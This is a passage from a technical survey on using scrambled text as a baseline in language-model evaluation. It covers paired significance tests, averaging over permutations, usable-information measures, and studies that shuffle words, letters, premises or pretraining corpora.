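Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to accept the first statement it reads, which in the original order is always the one the puzzle asks about. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, got 240 of 262 difficult puzzles right in the original order, and all 22 of its errors were answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no". Since each statement names its witness, shuffling removes nothing needed to solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to position,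 and GPT-4o's higher score is not evidence that it could answer without the information in the puzzle.

### Testing the difference on the same items

The intact and scrambled conditions use the same items, so an experimenter can compare them item by item. Suppose a test of 500 items gives these results:

| | Right when scrambled | Wrong when scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when intact** | 360 | 40 |
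| **Wrong when intact** | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent. On 440 items the two conditions agree, so those items give no indication of which condition is better. If scrambling made no difference, the other 60 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b items right only when intact and c right only when scrambled,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67.

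A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, and 6.67 corresponds to a probability of about 1 per cent. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 6.02 here. Treating the two conditions as separate samples of 500 items would give a probability of about 13 per cent and miss the effect.

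*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this advantage on 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. At the median, a standard unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. The paper also gives a borderline case, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 items, where the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.049 and an exact calculation gives 0.054. The exact calculation is preferable when a result is that close to the threshold or when few items change.

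Scrambled baselines need particular care here because the striking result is often that scrambling did no harm, and a non-significant test doesn't establish that. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest true difference that a paired test would detect four times out of five:

2.80 × √(d/n),

where n is the number of items and d is the share on which the conditions disagree. For the invented test, d is 60/500 and the result is 4.3 percentage points. In one of the paper's own comparisons, on 200 questions about videos, the split was 18 to 17. That looks like a tie, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more.

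To support a claim of no loss, the experimenter can decide in advance what loss would be negligible and check whether the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests for changes in a model's behaviour. Suppose the 60 items had split 33 to 27. The estimated loss would be 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 4.2. If the experimenter had set the limit at 3 points, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and losses above the limit.

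### Several permutations of each item

A single shuffle may happen to keep an important phrase together or break it apart, so the measured loss depends partly on which order the experimenter drew. Averaging over several shuffles of each item reduces this noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to each question. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second kind, which is often the larger. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

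The same reasoning applies to permutations. With n items and k permutations of each, the variance of the average loss is roughly

(σ²_items + σ²_orders / k) / n,

where σ²_items is the variance between items and σ²_orders is the variance between orders of the same item. Suppose these are 0.09 and 0.12, and there are 500 items. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points with one permutation each and 1.4 with ten. Even unlimited permutations would only bring it down to 1.3, so beyond ten or so it is better to add items.

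Ten permutations of each of 500 items produce 5,000 results, but these results are not all independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points in this example, less than half the true figure. Miller makes the general point about related questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The usual remedy is to repeatedly draw whole items at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each item together, and recalculate the score for each sample. The software package *evalci* (2026) has this procedure built in. Recalculating all three scores for each sample also gives a confidence interval for R.

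The spread across permutations is also worth reporting. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, averages its measurements over 20 permutations of each prompt and plots the standard deviation. The spread within items matters too, because a scrambled score of 50 per cent could mean that the model answers half the items correctly in every order, or that it answers every item correctly in half its orders. The first pattern suggests that order is redundant for some items, while the second suggests that particular arrangements cause the errors.

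In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) used the language model Llama-3.1-8B to measure how much the order of earlier words helps predict later ones. The model received up to 1,024 tokens of context, either intact or shuffled, before a 30-token passage from the middle of each document. The score was perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the passage a higher probability. Each time the context grew, Barenholtz calculated the improvement per added token and subtracted the shuffled figure from the intact one.

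The scrambled text is therefore the baseline in this design, and subtracting its score leaves the benefit of order. Comparing the intact context with no context would have been misleading, because longer contexts lowered perplexity even for random tokens. After the subtraction, the benefit was near zero for random tokens. For real texts, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the distance d, as 1/d^α with an average α of 1.04 across ten collections in seven languages.

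The main analysis used only one permutation for each passage and context length. Barenholtz then repeated it with 20 permutations on a smaller set of documents, and the average α was again 1.04. The values for individual collections changed much more. α fell from 1.43 to 1.16 for French talks and rose from 0.71 to 0.87 for Finnish prose, so the gap between them shrank from 0.72 to 0.29. The fitted curve for Finnish explained 97 per cent of the variance, up from 55 per cent. One permutation was enough to estimate the overall average, but it would have greatly exaggerated the difference between these two collections.

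Shuffling the whole context moves nearby words far away, so the subtraction does not isolate the effect of distant words' order. When Barenholtz shuffled only the words within one band of distances and left the nearer text intact, the benefit of order fell more steeply, with an exponent of about 1.3.

### Usable information

Llama's training text was mostly in normal order, so shuffled context may hurt its predictions simply because it is unfamiliar. One way to separate unfamiliarity from lost information is to train a new model on the shuffled text and measure how well it predicts.

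Xu, Zhao and colleagues provide a measure for this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information as the original, even for a reader who cannot decrypt it. Usable information counts only what a given family of models, V, can extract. Let X be the text and Y the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the average surprise of the best model in V when its input is blank, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y|X) is the average surprise of the best model that sees the text. The usable information is the difference, in bits:

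I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The experimenter trains one model on blank inputs and another on the text, then tests both on unseen items. To study a scramble τ, the experimenter trains a third model on scrambled text and calculates I_V(τ(X) → Y), its improvement over the blank-input model in bits. Dividing this by I_V(X → Y), the same improvement for the original text, gives the fraction of the benefit that remains after scrambling.

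With three equally common labels, a blank input leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of surprise. If a model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 with intact text and 0.7 with scrambled text, the surprise is 0.32 and 0.51 bits. Subtracting these from 1.58 gives 1.26 and 1.07 bits of usable information, so the scrambled text retains 85 per cent. The blank-input baseline also accounts for unbalanced answers. In the witness puzzles, a model that ignored the text and always gave "no" its base-rate probability would have 91 per cent accuracy but no usable information.

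In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) applied the measure to SNLI by fine-tuning BERT on several versions of the data. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the average usable information in bits for each correct label.

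| Input | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, intact | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both sentences, tokens shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Second sentence only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

Shuffled text retained between 92 and 95 per cent of the usable information. The second sentence alone, a partial-input baseline, gave about half. Measured from that baseline instead of from zero, shuffled text still retained between 84 and 91 per cent of the benefit. Most of what BERT could learn about these labels was therefore available without word order. Stronger models should be able to extract at least as much from the same words, so the result is mainly about SNLI and is likely to hold for those models too.

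The negative values in the last row arise because these are averages over single items, and a model can give the correct label less probability after reading a text than it would have without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a recent application of the measure, also notes this.

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained small next-word prediction models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. They damaged 512 tokens of earlier context in various ways and left the text after it intact. The floor was a model without the earlier context. They report the share of usable information that the damage removed, which is 1 − R. The table converts their results to retained benefit, for the first 256 tokens after the damaged context and for the next 256.

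| Damage to the earlier context | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | 83% | 86% |
| Shuffle three-word blocks | 69% | 50% |
| Shuffle all the words | 59% | 16% |
| Replace with an earlier passage of the document | 45% | 31% |

At the longer distance, the full shuffle helped the model less than a different passage from the same document did. With that passage as the floor, the retained benefit of the full shuffle would be 25 per cent for the first 256 tokens and −22 per cent for the next 256. These percentages are shares of a small total, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 per cent. The paper's abstract says shuffling within sentences removes less than 15 per cent of the information at both distances, but its results show a loss of 55 per cent at the longer one.

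O'Connor and Andreas also took a model trained on ordinary text and damaged the context only at test time. Most kinds of damage raised the prediction error considerably, including deleting function words such as "the" and "of". Yet models trained without function words in the earlier context slightly outperformed the model with the full context at the longer distance, so the intact score is not always an upper limit. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletion reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn chance patterns in the training text.

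Retraining on scrambled text shows whether the text still contains information that a model could learn to use. Scrambling text only at test time shows how well an existing model handles it, which is what matters if the model is already in use. A model can therefore do much worse on text scrambled at test time even when retraining would recover most of the lost performance.

O'Connor and Andreas found a small loss when they shuffled whole sentences in long contexts. Barenholtz, who used a much larger model and damaged text only at test time, similarly found that sentence order mattered mainly within the last hundred tokens or so. Further back, most of the benefit came from the sentences themselves, regardless of their order.

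## Scrambling the words of a question or sentence

The most direct scrambled baseline is to shuffle the words of the test items, without changing the model, and score its responses against the original answers. Studies of text classifiers published in 2020 and 2021 established this approach, but they differ in which items they keep, how often they shuffle them and what they count as a correct response.

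### Shuffled sentences and text classifiers

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested classifiers built on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all released in 2018 or 2019. They fine-tuned each model separately for several GLUE tasks. They then kept only the items a classifier had answered correctly, and randomly dropped some until the two possible answers were equally common. Each classifier's score on the unscrambled items was therefore 100 per cent, while random guessing would give 50 per cent.

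They shuffled only one sentence in each item, so in a paraphrase task the second sentence stayed intact. If a shuffle reproduced the original, they drew another. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct, averaged over the three models and, for the shuffles, ten random orders. The last column gives the retained benefit for the word shuffle, where guessing counts as zero.

| Task | Words shuffled | Three-word blocks shuffled | Two nouns swapped | Retained benefit |
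|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 1% |
| Does the text imply the sentence? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 51% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 66% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 68% |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 79% |

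Pham and colleagues' main finding is that 75 to 90 per cent of correct predictions stayed correct when the words were shuffled, on every task except the grammar one. But guessing would have kept half of them correct, so the classifiers retained 51 to 79 per cent of their advantage over guessing. However, testing only items the classifiers had first answered correctly exaggerates the loss. Some of those answers were lucky and could only change from right to wrong, while the test left out items that a shuffle would have changed from wrong to right.

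Swapping nouns is a harder test on some tasks than on others. A swap turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which no longer asks the same thing as the question it is paired with. Yet the classifiers kept 86.9 per cent of their answers on this task. Even if they kept every "no", they must still have answered "yes" for about 74 per cent of the pairs they had matched before the swap. Swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes the verdict, so a careful reader would also keep nearly all the answers.

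Some of the cues were easy to find. In the film reviews, the sentiment of a single prominent word predicted the label at least 60 per cent of the time. In the tasks with two texts, parts of the models' attention matched similar words across the texts regardless of position.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested models on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled the words of each item 100 times, moving every word from its original position each time. On MNLI, a large version of RoBERTa labelled 90.6 per cent of the intact items correctly. For 98.7 per cent of the items, it gave the correct label for at least one of the 100 shuffles.

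The second figure counts an item as correct if any of 100 attempts succeeds, so its higher value does not show that shuffling helps. A model that guessed at random among the three labels each time would miss all 100 times with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, so it would score almost 100 per cent.

The share of shuffles that RoBERTa labelled correctly is more useful. It was 70.7 per cent for items the model had originally got right, and 38.3 per cent for items it had got wrong but labelled correctly after at least one shuffle. These figures imply an average accuracy of about 67 per cent on shuffled text, close to Whitammer and colleagues' result for BERT. At that accuracy, RoBERTa would keep about 60 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

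A pure bag-of-words classifier would give every shuffle of an item the same label, so the two shares would be 100 and 0 per cent. None of the models did this, although InferSent, an older kind of network, came closer on the first share than RoBERTa, with 84.2 per cent. RoBERTa also kept the correct label more often when a shuffle left words surrounded by the same parts of speech as before. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa was partly reconstructing the sentences.

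They nevertheless conclude that these models do not "know syntax" in a systematic, humanlike way. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because most of the word order in MNLI sentences is redundant, as Whitammer and colleagues' reconstructions showed.

### What counts as a correct answer

Keeping the original labels after a shuffle can cause correct responses to be marked as errors, as happened in the grammar task. The classifiers correctly called most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, but they scored about 50 per cent because half the sentences had been acceptable before the shuffle and were still labelled that way. The original label is still reasonable for a shuffled film review full of words like "joyless".

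Inference tasks are more contentious. On one standard account of meaning, a sentence implies another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. A string of shuffled words isn't true or false in any situation, so Sinha and colleagues regard the task as undefined for it. They suggest that a model might answer "neither" every time, guess among the labels, or treat the sentence as if it were intact. If the original labels are balanced, the first two strategies would each score about a third against them. A high score could therefore mean that a model interprets shuffled text well or that it fails to detect the shuffling.

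Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, also hold that such items have no correct label. They therefore compared RoBERTa's answer on each damaged item with its own answer on the intact one, which avoids the marking problem. On MNLI, where chance agreement would be 33 per cent, they found:

| Damage to the second sentence | Same answer as before |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens so that no neighbouring pair survives | 79.4% |
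| Sort the tokens alphabetically | 79.1% |
| Delete the half of the tokens that matter least to the model | 69.4% |
| Overwrite that half with copies of an important token | 49.7% |

RoBERTa's average confidence in its answers was 98.3 per cent on intact items and 94.6 per cent on damaged ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model would have answered at random and with low confidence, because the damage erases any informative signal.

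That is too strong for a shuffle. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that shuffled text kept more than 90 per cent of the usable information about the label on SNLI, a similar task. Gupta and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since classifiers they fine-tuned only on shuffled MNLI sentences reached about 97 per cent of normal accuracy on intact ones. Their finding about confidence is more damaging, because the confidence scores would have given a user almost no warning that the input was unreadable.

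However, a classifier with three labels cannot mark its input as invalid, and ordinary fine-tuning does not reward it for recognising scrambled sentences. Models can learn to do so. When Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa on damaged examples, it identified 97.1 per cent of the damaged MNLI items, while its accuracy on intact items fell from 87.3 to 85.4 per cent. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, also trained models to label shuffled text invalid, which made them significantly more sensitive to word order. Sinha and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on shuffled sentences, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI.

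The right way to score answers depends on the purpose of the test. Keeping the original labels makes sense for measuring how much information survives a scramble. To test whether a system detects bad input, an experimenter has to let it decline to answer and count that response as correct.

### How people do on scrambled sentences

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two experts in inference tasks, one of them a linguist. The experts scored 58.1 and 37.8 per cent, where guessing would give about a third. RoBERTa scored 100 per cent on the same pairs, but only because the researchers had selected shuffles that it labelled correctly. Its average of about 67 per cent over all shuffles is a fairer comparison, and the better expert was about 9 points below that. The 20-point gap between the experts suggests that two people are too few to set a human standard.

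Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to reconstruct damaged items as well as they could and then label them. The workers chose the original label 35 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for intact items. But only 50 of the 450 damaged items were random shuffles. Some of the others had a sentence replaced with a single word or with a sorted copy of its partner, which made the original label impossible to recover, so 35 per cent is probably too low an estimate for shuffled sentences. In a separate task, workers judged 94 per cent of the shuffled sentences to be meaningless, compared with 8 per cent of the intact ones.

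*On the utility of enhancing BERT syntactic bias with Token Reordering Pretraining* (El Mesbahi, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Mollica and others (2020) in which people understood mildly scrambled sentences more easily if the local word order was preserved.

### Scrambled letters and large models

Some large language models can restore a scrambled text on request. A high score on scrambled input may therefore mean that the model recovered the original text, which was a less likely explanation for older classifiers.

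Cao and colleagues largely avoided the label problem by scrambling only the evidence and leaving the question intact. If a passage reports who won a golf tournament, scrambling its letters doesn't change the correct answer. They took their questions from news published between March and August 2023, so that models were unlikely to know the answers already. In each word, they scrambled all the letters, all but the first, or all but the first and last. They left digits unchanged.

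GPT-4 restored the sentences almost perfectly under all three scrambles, removing more than 95 per cent of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to recover the original. When answering questions with every word of the evidence fully scrambled, it kept 87.8 per cent of the benefit that the original evidence gave over random letters. The other models did much worse as the scramble became more severe.

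GPT-4 also handled scrambling better than GPT-3.5-turbo on mathematical word problems. When Cao and colleagues fully scrambled the words of the problem but left the worked examples in the prompt intact, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8 to 29.9 per cent. The digits stayed intact, which may have helped both models. On scrambled dialogues, accuracy tended to fall more on arithmetic questions than on other kinds, even for GPT-4.

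Two studies from 2025 looked at how models identify scrambled words. *Word Form Matters* separately varied how much a word was scrambled and how much text surrounded it, with five levels of each, in three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of the scrambled word and the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was close to 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out all the surrounding words made little difference.

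This suggests that the models relied on the letters and hardly used context. But the experiment used only words of at least ten letters and always kept the first and last letters in place, so the scrambled letters seldom fit any other word. It also measured similarity between representations, and a model might use context differently when answering a question.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often a word with scrambled inner letters could also be a different word. They took the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and sorted each word's inner letters alphabetically, which gives "form" and "from" the same spelling. Only 1,372 words, or about 0.1 per cent, ended up spelled the same as another. Sorting all the letters raised the number to 13,904, or about 1.3 per cent.

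These percentages understate how often a reader would face an ambiguous word, because the second group includes common words such as "who" and "how". The average frequencies in the study imply about 2.5 million occurrences of ambiguous words after sorting the inner letters and about 36 million after sorting all the letters. The corpus contains about 100 million words, so sorting all the letters makes roughly a third of the words in running text ambiguous without context.

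Context resolves most of these cases. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each ambiguous word in its original sentence and checked which of the possible words BERT gave the highest probability. It was the correct word about 97 per cent of the time under both kinds of sorting. The rest of the sentence was intact, so the task was easier than reading a fully scrambled passage. Many choices were also easy because one candidate was rare, such as "whit" as an alternative to "with".

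The two studies are compatible. The letters of a long word are usually enough to identify it, so context adds little, but short words with all their letters scrambled often need context. Neither study shows how much a large model relies on context when it reads a whole scrambled passage.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on ordinary and letter-sorted text. The average GLUE score was 0.712 for ordinary text, 0.675 with the inner letters of each word sorted and 0.694 with all the letters sorted. Four times as much training raised the score for sorted inner letters to 0.709 but did not change the score for fully sorted words. Sorting always gives a word the same new spelling, so the models could learn that spelling like any other word and did not have to unscramble it.

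### Recognising, explaining and restoring an order

A model's attempt to restore a shuffled sentence is hard to grade because several orders may be acceptable. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* avoids this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one conventional order. Twelve models received all 23 other orders of each expression and had to give the original and a one-line explanation of its meaning.

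Without written reasoning, the models restored between 12 and 31 per cent of the expressions. People restored between 46.5 and 88.6 per cent, depending on the script. A random rearrangement would succeed about 4 per cent of the time, so the models' average of 5.7 per cent in Korean was barely better than chance. The paper attributes the low Korean score to the writing system, because a Korean syllable often has no meaning of its own, while a single Chinese character usually does.

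The models could often give a plausible explanation even when they failed to restore the order. One expression, literally "topple state, topple city", describes an extremely beautiful woman. When its characters were scrambled, a DeepSeek model still explained this meaning correctly, while the smaller Qwen-3-8B wrote about a country and its cities falling to an enemy.

The paper concludes that access to meaning and exact restoration are different abilities. The evidence is mixed, because the explanation scores are composites that cannot be compared directly with a percentage of exact matches. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote out its reasoning first, its restoration rate rose from 20 to 62 per cent. One measure of its explanations hardly changed, at 0.47 and 0.48, but another, which checks whether the explanation is compatible with a reference meaning, rose from 0.58 to 0.95. The large rise in restoration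 also shows that a low score without reasoning can greatly underestimate what a model can repair. The gains varied, and Qwen-3-8B did slightly worse with reasoning.

Recognising the right order is much easier. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *GhazalBench*, gave models the first verse of a couplet by the Persian poet Hafez and asked them to choose between the real second verse and a copy with its words shuffled. Both options contain the same words, so a model that ignored order would score 50 per cent. In another version, the models had to write the second verse, with or without its shuffled words in the prompt. An answer counted as correct if it was within about 20 per cent of the original by edit distance.

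| Model | Chose the real verse over the shuffled copy | Wrote the verse without help | Wrote the verse from its shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.4% | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.0% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first column shows that none of these models is completely insensitive to word order. A model could prefer the original verse because it is grammatical or familiar, so the result doesn't show that the models understood it.

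GPT-5.2 was much worse at writing the verse with the shuffled words than with no help, even though the words only added information. A scrambled text can therefore lower a score below the no-help baseline by interfering with the model's recall. But for Shakespeare's sonnets, the shuffled words raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 92.6 to 98.0 per cent. How well a model handles shuffled words depends on the text as well as the model, so a result from well-known English texts may not carry over to Persian.

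### When order should make no difference

In some tasks, scrambling part of the input doesn't change the correct answer. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) asked models to count the addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis in a list with clear separators and no duplicates. Accuracy on the best and worst kinds of item differed by 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline figure of more than 40 per cent therefore comes from o3 alone.

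Shuffling the tokens inside each item does not change the number of items, but it changed accuracy substantially, especially in the stronger model. (Claude was not included in this test because its tokeniser is not public.) Ríos-García and colleagues take the change in accuracy as evidence that counting depends on what the items mean. Another possible cause is that the model splits the shuffled text into different tokens, which would change the list's length in tokens and fill it with unfamiliar strings. They found that differences between kinds of item persisted when the lists had equal numbers of tokens, but that check used intact items.

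Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reordered the premises of logic problems. Each problem contained facts about a person and rules with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and the model had to prove a conclusion that always followed from them. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. The table shows results for problems that needed twelve rules and contained no irrelevant ones. Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of the rules matched the order of the proof.

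| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo, correct | GPT-4-turbo, invented a fact | PaLM 2-L, correct | PaLM 2-L, invented a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the proof (τ = 1) | 96.5% | 1.5% | 88.0% | 8.5% |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 11.5% | 74.5% | 14.5% |
| τ = 0 | 82.0% | 10.0% | 65.5% | 21.5% |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5% | 10.0% | 59.5% | 29.0% |
| Reversed (τ = −1) | 84.0% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 30.0% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule needed a fact they had not yet proved, they sometimes stated it without proof. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved further from the order of the proof, but GPT-4-turbo did worst at τ = 0.5 and better with the rules reversed. Chen and colleagues point out that a reversed list suits a proof that works backwards from the conclusion.

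These errors are the opposite of the ones researchers suspected in BERT-era classifiers. A model that ignored the order of the rules would have scored the same in every row.

Chen and colleagues also rewrote 220 school mathematics problems with their sentences in a different order. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 per cent, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3 to 51.8. These falls are probably larger than random reordering would cause, because a program tried different orders until it found one that made a model fail, and the people rewriting the problems used that order if it preserved the answer.

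Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to read. In one, a man withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The problem mentions only at the end that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct solution subtracts those 10 bills from the original 50 first and arrives at 240 five-dollar bills. The models subtracted them last or made another mistake, and one answered 290. People usually describe events in the order they happened, so moving that sentence removes a useful clue even though the problem can still be solved.

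*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the problem persisted in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by reordering whole sentences, passages or answer options without changing the text within them. The table shows F1 scores for prompts without worked examples. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, reordered | GPT-4o mini, original | GPT-4o mini, reordered |
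|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences equivalent? | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Which of two answers would a person prefer? | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Which passage best answers a query? | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Guan and colleagues note that the drops were larger in tasks with longer inputs. Adding worked examples did not reliably help. Even with them, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.55 to 0.48 on the second task. The paper divides each drop by the reordered score instead of the original one, which makes its percentage changes slightly larger than usual.

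GPT-4o mini's score on the first task stayed at 0.67, but its individual answers may still have changed, with gains and losses cancelling out.

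## Training language models on scrambled text

When researchers scramble the pretraining corpus and not just the test items, they test what a model can learn without normal word order, mainly from which words occur together and how often. However, if they then fine-tune the model on ordered text, it can learn about word order at that stage.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, a separate paper from the inference study by the same lead author. They used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. They pretrained it on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, three times for each version of the corpus.

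The basic version shuffled each sentence once and moved every word from its original place. Other versions kept randomly chosen runs of two, three or four words together and shuffled these runs with the leftover words. In the four-word version, a six-word sentence becomes one intact run and two loose words.

One of the two main controls replaced the corpus with words drawn at random according to their frequency, so words from the same sentence no longer stayed together. The other kept the text intact but removed RoBERTa's position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each token's place. Without them, the model treats its input as an unordered bag of tokens.

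All the models were then fine-tuned on ordered text from GLUE and from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs share most of their words. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in the last column, the retained benefit of shuffled words, with the model trained on randomly drawn words as the floor.

| Task | Normal text | Four-word runs shuffled | Words shuffled | No position embeddings | Words drawn by frequency | Retained benefit |
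|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 87% |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 87% |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 84% |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 76% |
| RTE | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 74% |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 68% |

On average, shuffling words lowered scores by 3.3 points and shuffling four-word chunks lowered them by 1.3. Scores on CoLA, the grammaticality task, varied too much between runs for a useful comparison.

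The PAWS result is the most surprising, because the words alone seldom show whether two PAWS sentences mean the same thing. A model pretrained on shuffled sentences must have learned to use word order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the fine-tuning text too and evaluating on ordered text. Accuracy hardly changed on QNLI and on QQP, the question-matching task, so those tasks require little information about word order. It fell noticeably on the others, especially PAWS, RTE and CoLA. They note that PAWS may also contain a shortcut, since other researchers found that the distance between swapped words gives a clue to the answer.

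The models differed more on tests without fine-tuning. In one, the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The normal model scored 91.2, the word-shuffled model 59.0 and the model trained on shuffled four-word runs 66.9. Pretraining on ordered text therefore taught the normal model some grammar that the GLUE scores barely reflect.

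Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked language models succeed largely because they learn statistics about which words occur together, which give fine-tuning a useful starting point. They leave open whether this means most language tasks need little grammar or the field needs harder tests.

### Order left in the shuffled corpus

Abdou and colleagues examined the same models in their reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations of ordinary sentences to predict which of two words came first. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 81.5 per cent of the time for the normal model, 66.0 for the word-shuffled model and 50.4 for the model without position embeddings.

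They take this as evidence that the shuffled model retained information about natural word order. The test is weaker than it looks, because the model received the sentences in their normal order, with position embeddings attached. The classifier may have detected only positions that the model had carried through to its last layer. Their analysis of the training text is more convincing, since it identifies three ways in which order survived the shuffle.

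The shuffled text still carried some information about order, mainly because Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before the tokeniser cut them into pieces. If the tokeniser cuts "joyless" into "joy" and "less", those pieces stay next to each other and in the right order every time the word occurs. A model can learn from many such words that neighbouring positions matter. Consistent with this, the shuffled model's attention favoured adjacent tokens even in its early layers, while attention in the model without position embeddings was spread more evenly.

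Short sentences also keep some of their original neighbouring pairs by chance. The third trace comes from sentence length. Short and long sentences tend to use different words ("thank" is common in short ones), and only long sentences have a thirtieth token, so a token's position gives some information about which word it is likely to be, even after a perfect shuffle.

Abdou and colleagues tested the effect of sentence length by training small models on randomly drawn words. When the words for all sentences came from one pool, the position embeddings showed no pattern. When short and long sentences had separate pools, a pattern appeared. A pattern also appeared when real text was shuffled after tokenisation, though it was weaker than when the text was shuffled before. These models were too small for fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the GLUE score depended on the leaked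 order information.

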